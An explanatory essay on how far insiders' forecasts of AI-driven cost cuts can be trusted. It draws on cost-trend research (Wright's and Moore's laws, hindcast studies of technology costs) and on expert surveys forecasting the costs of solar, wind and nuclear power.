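# How reliable are insiders' forecasts of how fast AI will cut production costs?

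## What a forecast of falling costs says, and how to score it

When investors choose what to fund and officials plan for lost jobs, they often rely on forecasts that a new technology will make something much cheaper. In recent years people have made many such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), predicting that it will make films, software and services for a fraction of what they cost now and replace many of the people who do the work. Many of these forecasts come from insiders, meaning people whose work gives them close knowledge of the technology or industry, such as executives, founders, engineers and specialist researchers.

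In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic about what models would be able to do. But he also sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and some confident forecasts of cheaper products and job losses have missed. Insiders have forecast capabilities better than economic effects partly because these are different things, though a single headline can easily combine them.

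### Four claims in one headline

Take an invented headline, "AI to make animation 90% cheaper". A reader could understand it in four ways.

- The price claim: the unit price of AI falls. A unit price is the price of one standard piece of input or output, such as a watt of solar panel. For AI text the usual unit is a million tokens, a token being the small piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, in which companies count and bill AI use.
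- The time claim: some task, such as drawing a background, takes less time.
- The cost claim: the finished film has a lower production cost, which means everything it costs to deliver the film, including the steps AI does not touch.
- The jobs claim: animators lose work because a machine does it. This is displacement, as distinct from a machine helping an animator with a task.

Well-known forecasts fall under different items on this list. Jeffrey Katzenberg's 2023 forecast that AI would cut animation work by 90% is closest to a time claim. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code. His forecast is about who or what does one task, and it leaves open what the software will cost.

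The price claim can be true even if the jobs claim is false. A support centre might spend $10 million a year, $200,000 of it on tokens. If the price of tokens falls by 90% and the centre uses no more of them, it saves $180,000, or 1.8% of its costs, without shortening any calls or losing any staff.

Suppose instead that a tool cuts the hours needed for each unit of output by 40%. A firm then needs 40% fewer people if its sales stay the same, but just as many as before if its sales grow by two thirds. That is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the effect of productivity gains on employment as positive or negative depending on demand.

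The effect of automation on pay also depends on the make-up of the job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) describes jobs as collections of complementary tasks. He argues that automating 75% of the tasks can raise the worker's pay, because the remaining quarter becomes the scarce part. His example is radiologists, who do more than read scans. He expects pay to fall where AI takes over every task, as he thinks it may for Uber drivers.

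### The exposed share

Some arithmetic connects the time claim to the cost claim. Let C be the production cost, s the exposed share (the fraction of C that the new tool can affect at all), and r the fraction by which the tool cuts that part. The exposed part falls from sC to sC(1 − r), while the rest stays at (1 − s)C. The new total is C(1 − sr), so the whole cost falls by the fraction s × r.

For a $100 million film with s = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the exposed $60 million falls to $6 million and the other $40 million doesn't change. The film now costs $46 million, a fall of 54%. Even if the tool made the exposed work free, the film would still cost $40 million. For the cost of the whole film to fall by the headline's 90%, at least 90% of the budget would have to be exposed if that work became free, and all of it would have to be exposed if r stayed at 0.9.

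Computer scientists call the same limit Amdahl's law, under which the part of a program that cannot be split among processors caps the total speed-up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI. Economists speak of "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy with every task essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of Jones's argument. By the formula, then, free software would save the economy about 2%.

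Estimates of r often come from studies of productivity, but a gain in speed must be converted because it is a larger number than the saving it brings. A worker who produces 30% more per hour needs 23% less time for the same output (1 − 1/1.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts most gains at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments. If the exposed part of the film example is all labour, a 30% gain, the top of the workplace range, cuts the film's cost by 14%, to $86 million. That is well above $46 million, though a tool that replaces a task outright can save far more than one that speeds up the person doing it.

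The same multiplication has given very different answers when applied to a whole economy. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to Jones and Tonetti, this led him to expect less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over a decade, while two critics who disputed some of his empirical choices got 0.7. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his estimate with one from Anthropic and attributes the entire gap to the assumed gain per task.

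*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies a 19.9% share of tasks by a 175.1% productivity effect and a 57% labour share, and gets a gain of about 20% over ten years. The 175.1% cannot be a cost saving, because no saving can exceed 100%. If it means an increase in output per hour, the time saved is about 64%, and the same formula gives a cost reduction of roughly 7%. The formula therefore does not make a forecast reliable, but it does show which inputs to argue about.

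The calculation also has gaps. It assumes the same product at the same quality, but a director might well spend the saving on more elaborate shots. It treats s as fixed, but *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that once AI is good enough, firms may reorganise and give it a run of neighbouring steps together. A further step then comes under AI, and cost begins to fall more steeply. This matters even for a single film, so anyone forecasting a 90% fall should be able to explain which steps will become exposed that are not exposed today. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that, for a whole economy, the calculation leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research, but this objection has little force for the budget of one film.

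### Putting forecasts on one scale

"90% cheaper in three years" and "99% cheaper in 40 years" are hard to compare as they stand. An annual rate fixes that. If a cost falls by a fraction d over n years, the steady yearly fall is 1 − (1 − d)^(1/n). For 90% in three years, the remaining tenth is the product of three equal yearly factors, each about 0.46, so the cost falls by about 54% a year. (That this matches the film's total fall of 54% is a coincidence.)

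*Beyond the AI hype*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, gives two figures to convert. It cites an OpenAI employee, Dane Vahey, for a 99% fall in AI model prices in 18 months, and adds that the price of solar power took almost 40 years to fall that far.

| What falls | Total fall | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented headline, "90% cheaper" | 90% | 3 years | about 54% |
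| The film, if its saving took three years | 54% | 3 years | about 23% |
| AI model prices, Vahey's figure in CFG | 99% | 1.5 years | about 95% |
| Solar power, CFG | 99% | almost 40 years | about 11% |

The AI and solar rows show unit prices and the film row shows a production cost, so the table compares only how fast they fall. Vahey's figure also comes from a company that sells the product, and CFG hedges on whether it is accurate. An annual rate hides year-to-year variation, and a forecaster can make almost any trend look steep by picking a convenient starting year.

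### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast needs a stated quantity, a probability, and a horizon, which is the time between the forecast and the date by which it is meant to come true. It also needs a scope, because one firm halving its costs is a much smaller event than an industry doing so.

Most forecasts lack at least one of these. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little, largely because so many were impossible to judge. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast held that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", which gives dates but no standard for "reliable". Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. When researchers tried to check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a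 million inhabitants by 2000, their sources had figures for other years, so they had to do some guessing. Forecasts about AI and costs often have this problem, because few companies publish what a film or a piece of software cost them to make.

Executives' forecasts can also be hard to score because they leave terms undefined. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said Apple's iPhone had "no chance" of gaining "any significant market share". The forecast became famous as a blunder, but Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a book summary, uses it to show how much the verdict depends on the standard the forecaster had in mind. Although "no chance" is clear as a probability, the quoted words don't specify which market or by what year.

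Vague words for probability cause a similar problem. Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, reports in *Edge Master Class 2015* that people take "could" and "might" to mean any probability from about 10% to about 85%. If an executive announces that a tool "could" cut costs by 90%, no outcome can prove the forecast wrong.

An accurate forecast may deserve little credit. If a price has fallen by 20% a year for two decades, predicting another 20% takes no insight, so the fair test is whether the forecast was more accurate than simply extending the trend. Open Philanthropy found that such baselines were usually missing.

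A forecast that can be scored can be wrong about size, timing or confidence. Suppose a cost was forecast to fall 90% in three years but takes four, at a steady rate. After three years it has fallen 82%, so a product that was supposed to cost $10 costs about $18. That miss can accurately be described as a year late or as nearly 80% over the forecast cost. Todd's rule of thumb for AI company leaders, that what they expected in six months took six to 18, describes an error of timing, where the forecast comes true later than expected. A forecast that ignored the exposed share may never come true. If only 60% of a film's cost is exposed and that share never grows, the film's total cost can't fall by 90%, however long it takes.

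Overconfidence is harder to see in a single case. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three kinds: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against others, and excessive precision in one's beliefs. The third matters most for numerical forecasts, and Graham, Harvey and Payne define it as giving ranges that are too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, measured it with more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns that executives gave over ten years. Actual returns should have landed inside the executives' 80% ranges about 80% of the time, but did so only 36% of the time. Executives who were badly miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms, so unfamiliarity with the stock market doesn't seem to excuse them.

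The Brier score is a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 when it comes true and 0.81 when it fails. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Ten forecasts at 90% average 0.09 if nine come true, but 0.41 if only five do, which is worse than always saying 50%. One miss at 90% is only weak evidence against a forecaster, since about one in ten such forecasts should miss.

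### Stake and reference class

A forecaster's stake is what he or she gains or loses if others believe the forecast, whether or not it comes true. A founder raising money benefits if investors believe the forecast now, and they will have paid long before its target date. Stakes can also encourage pessimism. Ballmer's company, for example, sold software for phones that competed with Apple's. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg blames inaccurate forecasts on optimism bias, which is sincere, and on deliberate "strategic misrepresentation". Outsiders usually cannot tell the two apart. Forecasters also face little pressure to be accurate. When Tetlock's co-author invited well-known pundits to join a scored tournament, more than 90% declined.

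Flyvbjerg's remedy is to begin with a reference class, the group of past cases whose outcomes are used to predict a new one. The forecaster takes an outside view, based on how costs actually moved in comparable projects, rather than an inside view based on a film project's own plan and tools. This leaves less room for the forecaster's hopes and motives, but they can still influence the choice of class, because any case belongs to many. For example, a $100 million film would cost about $71 million after three years if costs fell at solar power's yearly rate, but $10,000 at the rate Vahey gave for AI model prices.

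## What the cost records of past technologies show

Solar power and AI models are too few cases to show what yearly rate of cost decline is normal. Researchers have collected cost records for dozens of products, from beer to memory chips, and tested whether simple formulas fitted to the early years could predict the later ones. Their results provide a trend baseline that an insider's forecast should beat.

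### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aircraft cost to build. He found that the cost fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve:

cost = a × X^(−w)

Here X is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how steeply the cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), however large X already is, so each doubling cuts the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−w), which is called the learning rate.

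If w = 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. Each further 20% cut requires more additional units, since going from one unit to two takes one more unit and going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a thousand more. A 90% fall in unit cost takes a little over ten doublings, or about a 1,300-fold increase in cumulative production.

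A high learning rate doesn't guarantee a fast fall in cost, because the fall also depends on how quickly cumulative output grows. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated w for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Their estimates imply learning rates of 56% for sodium and 45% for transistors. Yet sodium became only 1.3% cheaper a year, while transistors became 39% cheaper, because cumulative output took nearly 60 years to double for sodium and little more than a year for transistors. Sodium's learning rate is also high partly because of how the researchers estimated output from before their records begin. Predicting costs from a learning rate therefore requires a forecast of production as well.

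The usual explanation of the law is learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find savings as they make more. But cheaper goods also sell more, so falling costs may explain some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues set this problem aside, and they cite other researchers who found large improvements in technologies with little production experience. The cause matters to a government that wants to make something cheaper by buying a lot of it, but a stable correlation may be enough for forecasting.

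Forecasters can also use the formula for a technology with no cost record. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to parts of fusion plants, such as magnet modules, that might get cheaper with repetition. In such a projection, the learning rate is an assumption, and the formula only calculates the costs that follow from it.

### Moore's law, and why the two agree

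Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have since widened the idea to other products. Under the generalised Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

B is the starting cost, t is time in years and m is the yearly rate of decline on a logarithmic scale. The cost falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−m) each year. This fraction is close to m for slow technologies (m = 0.10 means a fall of 9.5%) but well below it for fast ones (m = 0.84 means 57%).

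Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production and Moore's law ties it to time, but the two often give the same forecast. Devendra Sahal pointed out why in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage saving per doubling becomes a fixed percentage saving per year. Algebraically, m = w × g, where m is the rate at which cost falls over time and w is the exponent in Wright's law.

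Suppose w, the exponent in Wright's law, is 0.32 and cumulative production doubles every three years. The cost then falls 20% every three years, or about 7% a year, and Wright's law and Moore's law fit the cost record equally well. If growth then slows and each doubling takes six years, the cost still falls 7% a year under Moore's law, but only 3.6% under Wright's. A product that costs $100 when growth slows would cost $48 ten years later under Moore's law and $69 under Wright's.

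### Testing six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first statistically rigorous comparison of formulas for predicting technology costs. They gathered yearly production and inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each, and tested six formulas on the data.

| Formula | What cost depends on | How it did |
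|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the year before | Much like Wright |
| Moore, generalised | Time | Close behind, weaker at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's production (economies of scale) | Weaker at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's and cumulative production | Weaker at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

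The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what followed. For a record running from 1970 to 1990, for example, they would fit each formula to the data up to 1980 and forecast each later year, then repeat the process from 1981, and so on. Across all the records and starting years, this produced 37,745 forecast errors to compare.

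Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula from their final comparison because it did so badly. It had matched past costs closely but forecast costs in new years badly, which is the mark of overfitting. A formula with more adjustable parts fits the accidents in a record along with the trend. The other five formulas had similar errors. They found that errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

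A typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after three years, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. If the formula gives $10 for ten years from now, the product might well cost $15, or $6.50. These factors are converted from the error measure used by Nagy and colleagues, which is the square root of the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost. That measure starts at 0.16 to 0.19 and grows by about 0.025 a year. The 2.5% annual growth in the paper's summary refers to this square root, so reading it as an ordinary percentage makes the method seem much more accurate than it is.

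The hindcast that Wright's law narrowly won also favored it, because the researchers put the true later production figures into its formula. A real forecaster would have to estimate those figures, whereas Moore's law requires only the date. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 51 products, again treating future production as known, and Wright's law was still only slightly more accurate. They found that the difference was small because adding up production over many years smooths out its booms and slumps. Cumulative production therefore tends to follow a smooth curve that is hard to distinguish from the passage of time.

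### How far a trend can be trusted

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses only past costs to estimate how far off a trend forecast is likely to be. It models cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the model forecasts later prices from that higher level, whereas a fixed trend line would have the price return to its earlier path.

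To forecast, they take today's cost and apply the average past change for as many years as needed. The expected squared error, on the logarithmic scale, is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the horizon in years and m now stands for the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The τ term is the build-up of future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so a forecast that reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back has twice the squared error it would have if the drift were known exactly.

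Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for forecast errors with hindcasts on 53 technologies, using six years of data each time and looking up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. Cost changes tend to come in runs, with one good year likely to follow another, and a run moves the cost further than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and chose its size to match the observed errors, so part of the good fit comes from that choice. At longer horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

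Farmer and Lafond's own example is the solar module, without installation. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the drift had been −0.10 and K had been 0.15. The middle forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents. The standard error is 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76. A 95% range reaches 1.96 standard errors each way, a factor of about 4.4, so the price should land between 3 and 67 cents. The correction for runs widens the range to between 2 cents and $1.13. That agrees with Farmer and Lafond's estimate of a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

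For 2023, the same method gives a middle value of 30 cents per watt. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the cost of solar modules that year at $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents per watt, in 2020 dollars. The figure would be somewhat lower in the forecast's 2013 dollars, so modules have become cheaper slightly faster than the trend. The forecast has done fairly well, but this is not a hard test, because its 95% range for 2023 ran from about 7 cents to $1.25.

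With five yearly changes instead of 33, even the simple formula gives a much wider forecast range for 2030, from about 1 cent to $1.90. A product that went on sale in 2023 has fewer than five yearly price changes on record.

### Yearly rates from genome sequencing to nuclear power

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and list the average change in cost for each. The selection below is converted to ordinary percentages and includes the invented headline of 90% in three years for comparison.

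| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Years to fall 90% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequencing | 13 | 57% | 2.7 |
| Invented headline, "90% cheaper" | – | 54% | 3 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 4 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 4.6 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 5 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 6 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% | 19 |
| Solar modules | 34 | about 10% | 23 |
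| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | 7% | 33 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 58 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | over 100 |
| Motor gasoline | 23 | about 0% | – |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | none (cost rose) | – |

Of the 53 technologies that clearly improved, only five fell in cost by more than 12% a year, all of them in electronics or genomics. Only genome sequencing exceeded 54%. The median decline was about 7% a year, the rate for black-and-white televisions. The 95% annual decline that Vahey gave for AI model prices is faster than that of any technology on the list.

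Long-run averages can hide short periods of rapid decline, so they are a slightly unfair standard for judging a three-year forecast. Hard disks had large yearly shocks (K = 0.32). If those shocks were independent, prices would have fallen by an average of 54% a year or more, or about 90% in total, in roughly one three-year period in six. For transistors, which improved more steadily, the figure is about one in thirty. A 90% fall in three years is therefore rare for a whole technology but not unheard of, at least for the unit price of electronics.

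Technologies whose costs fall fastest are also the hardest to forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, K, the volatility of yearly cost changes, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. They know of no reason to have expected this relationship, but suggest that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

The same calculation applies to the headline forecast of a 90% fall. Suppose a cost had fallen 54% a year for five years and someone extended the trend for three more. K would be about 0.6 and the standard error about 1.3. The middle forecast would be a 90% fall, but the actual fall should be between 62% and 97% only two times in three, and the 95% range includes a small rise. An executive who announces 90% without a range either has information beyond the trend or is showing the excessive precision that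 Moore and Healy describe.

### Which technologies get into the records

All of these rates come from a database of products chosen largely because their data were easy to get. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures for a product whose basic unit had stayed the same. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database draws on experience curves already in print, so it is not a representative sample of products. People tend to publish such curves for products that got cheaper. The database also omits products that failed after four years or never came to market.

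Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including motor gasoline, crude oil and nuclear electricity, because they could not show that these were improving. That was reasonable for a study of how improvement proceeds, but a reference class based on these rates should include all 66. Restoring the 13 lowers the median rate of improvement only from about 7% to about 6% a year. The absence of products that never entered the database probably matters more, but nobody can measure its effect.

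The sample is also weighted toward chemicals, which account for 39 of the 53 improving technologies. The data for many of these come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The sample includes memory chips and milk, but no software, films or services. INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond work, has announced a programme to collect comparable data on how quickly AI tools spread and improve.

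Citing a single famous case makes the selection bias worse. *Metric selection bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes writers on technological stagnation for repeatedly citing Moore's law because it is a salient success, when a randomly chosen metric might have been the cost of shipping a kilogram from New York to Los Angeles. The same objection applies to defending a forecast about film budgets by citing computer chips.

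### When trends bend

Even a well-chosen trend can change. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch, found that costs follow Wright's law almost perfectly, but also that the curve became steeper around 2010. A forecaster who fitted the whole record in 2010 would have underestimated how fast costs would fall. Nagy and colleagues report evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law is a good approximation only over shorter ones.

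Production growth also changes, and when it does, Moore's law and Wright's law give different cost forecasts. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 histories of how technologies spread and found that they follow S-shaped curves, with fast growth that later levels off. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 at their present growth rates, so growth has to slow before then. For 2050, they forecast solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible growth. They consider the choice between the laws unsettled. They cite a study of production in the Second World War which indicates that extra demand did push costs down, as Wright's law implies, but also found that a plain exponential trend predicted costs about as well.

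Farmer and Lafond expected that figures on production, research spending or patents would improve on their simple method. A recent test of a related question suggests that such improvements are hard to achieve. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) forecast advances in technical capability, not cost, for each year from 2005 to 2023. In most years, a model with four measures of past advances ranked the likely advances better than one that also had twenty indicators about the products on the market. The added indicators made the more confident predictions too confident.

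### Standard units and whole products

Almost every series in these databases tracks the cost of one unit of a standard good, such as a watt of solar module or a transistor, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for most of what people buy. Farmer and Lafond admit that some of their own units are doubtful, since a television set at the end of their record was far better than one at the start. They say that excluding every questionable case would have left little data. Films have no standard unit, so nobody can plot the cost of "one film" over 30 years without deciding how to compare a drama to a film with space battles.

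Some of the series record prices where costs were not available. A company may at first sell below cost to win customers and raise its prices later, so its price initially falls faster than its cost.

Spending can rise even as unit prices fall. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubled about every two years under Moore's law, and each transistor became far cheaper. *The real cost of sequencing* describes a companion rule, Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years, making it far more expensive to enter the business.

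The cost record of wind power may be the most useful one for forecasting production costs, because Baumgärtner and Farmer split it into parts. The cost of the turbines fell about 4% a year, while the rest of the investment, which includes installation, permits and other equipment, did not get cheaper. For solar power, the costs of the modules and of the rest of the system both fell about 12% a year. Wind power was more than ten times cheaper than solar power in 1980 and is now slightly more expensive on average. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

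When only some of a product's costs fall, the total cannot drop below the costs that stay the same. Suppose a product costs $100, half for parts that get 12% cheaper each year and half for labor that stays the same price. The total falls 6% in the first year. Someone who extended that rate would forecast a cost of $54 after ten years and $16 after thirty, but the actual cost would be $64 and then $51, because the parts make up a shrinking share of the total. A record of the total cost shows this slowdown only after it has begun.

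Baumgärtner and Farmer think the difference probably has a physical cause. Turbines became cheaper per unit of output largely by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install, whereas solar panels stayed about the same size. An engineer who installed turbines could have predicted this, even though a formula fitted to turbine prices would not have captured it.

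## How energy experts forecast the cost of solar, wind and nuclear power

People who install turbines know things about cost that price records don't show, so their forecasts should be more accurate than a formula's. Energy is the best field for testing this because researchers have surveyed hundreds of specialists fairly carefully, electricity is measured in a standard unit, and many of the forecast dates have passed.

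### Asking specialists for a median and a range

The usual method is expert elicitation, a structured survey or interview that asks specialists for probabilities as well as a best guess. Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues describe the steps in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*. Researchers first define a quantity whose value everyone will be able to agree on when the forecast date arrives. For power plants this is often the levelized cost, the total cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime divided by all the electricity it produces. The researchers then pick the experts, test the questions on a few of them, and specify what to assume about outside conditions, most often the size of the public research budget.

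Researchers then ask about uncertainty, often by having each expert give three costs: a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile. The expert sees a 10% chance that the true cost will be below the first, a 50% chance that it will be below the second, and a 10% chance that it will be above the third. An expert who answers $30, $45 and $65 per megawatt-hour is therefore claiming an 80% chance that the cost will be between $30 and $65. Some researchers instead name a cost and ask how likely the technology is to reach it. Asking both ways shows whether an expert's answers are consistent, but it takes longer, and only 18% of the energy studies that Verdolini and colleagues list did so.

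Asking experts for forecasts has advantages over using trend formulas. A formula needs a cost record, which a new kind of battery doesn't have. Experts may know of unpublished results, and they can foresee a break in a trend. Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, for example, got cheaper much faster after 1985, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic.

Experts can know a technology well and still be poor at estimating probabilities. Like other people, they tend to stay close to the first figure they see (a bias called anchoring) and to the way things are now. They are also usually overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow. Verdolini and colleagues cite older experiments in which overconfidence got worse as the questions got harder, and shrank when people answered similar questions repeatedly and learned how they had done. Someone who forecasts the cost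 of nuclear power in 2030 gets little such practice.

### Six technologies, scored in 2019

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison of cost forecasts elicited from experts with forecasts from trend formulas, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took forecasts that started from various past years and compared them with what each technology cost in 2019. The trend forecasts came from four methods based on Wright's law or Moore's law. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service.

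The formulas' forecasts were more accurate than the experts'. Meng and colleagues compared ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times in ten, and the formulas' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The formulas' medians were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods tended to overestimate costs. Meng's co-author Elena Verdolini explains in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that the median forecasts for five of the six technologies were higher than the cost in 2019.

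This comparison is too small to settle the matter, as its authors acknowledge. No forecast covered more than ten years, and some of the experts' ranges did contain the true cost. The six technologies also aren't independent tests, because they all belong to one sector. If the same climate policies pushed most of their costs down, those policies would have made every method look too cautious.

Meng and colleagues think progress did accelerate, and they point to widespread policies along with social and market forces. A formula that carries the past rate of progress forward misses any acceleration. Experts could have seen the change coming, but a bold forecast could hurt their reputations. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already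 fallen that much in a decade.

### The wind experts of 2015 and 2020

Two surveys of wind specialists show this caution in more detail. A team led by Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, asked specialists in 2015 what wind power would cost, and in 2020 it asked 140 specialists similar questions. Between 2014 and 2019, the levelized cost of onshore wind fell by 28–36% and that of offshore wind by 28–49%, depending on the estimate. Wiser, Rand and Seel (2021) show in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* that actual costs fell below even the low case from 2015, which the experts had given a one-in-ten chance.

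A trend line would have predicted the cost of onshore wind no better than the experts did. Over the long run, onshore wind had become 10–20% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 it became 35–46% cheaper per doubling. For offshore wind, a trend line would have done worse than the experts. Some studies showed offshore costs rising between 2000 and 2014, so extending that trend would have meant forecasting a further rise. The experts correctly expected costs to fall and were wrong only about how fast. The formulas' better results in 2019 therefore don't show that formulas forecast better than experts for every technology or starting year.

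The experts were also partly right about why costs would fall. In 2015 they named growth in turbine size as the most important source of savings, and expected the typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030. By 2019 it had reached 7, nearly half of the expected growth in less than a third of the time. Competitive auctions, in which developers bid to supply power at the lowest price, probably lowered costs too. Interest rates and steel prices also fell, and the survey had asked experts to ignore such changes. Allowing for them narrows the gap between forecast and actual costs by only about 5% of the cost of onshore wind.

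For onshore wind, the more accurate experts tended to know the whole system, not just one component, and to know more than one region. They also forecast lower costs and gave wider ranges. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference. Costs fell sharply in those five years, so optimists were bound to look accurate, and only a period of disappointing progress would show whether they had any special skill.

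In 2020 the experts expected levelized costs to fall by 17–35% by 2035 across the three kinds of wind power in the survey, or roughly 1–3% a year, although costs had recently been falling by at least 6% a year. They expected about the same percentage decline as the experts surveyed in 2015, but from a much lower starting cost, so their forecasts for 2050 were about half as high as the earlier ones. Expecting a slowdown may turn out to be sensible, since Wiser and colleagues call the recent pace a historical anomaly, but it also looks like anchoring on a familiar rate.

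### Widening the range

Specialists may give narrow ranges because they focus on the technology and overlook the policy, economic and social factors that could shape it. An engineer who designs wind turbine blades can estimate how long blades might get, but may have no view on whether governments will switch to auctions. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on these factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. The researchers propose alternating between consulting technical specialists and consulting people who understand public policy and how technologies spread.

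The wind surveys fit this idea, since people with broad knowledge did better in them. But a wider range is an improvement only if outcomes fall inside it about as often as they should, and the pilot measured only the width. Experts also give more optimistic best-case costs when interviewed in person than in other formats, so part of any range reflects the survey method rather than the technology.

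### Solar power against the models, and against 2026

The computer models that governments consult on climate policy were especially poor at forecasting the cost of solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing a solar system would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020, but it cost about $20.

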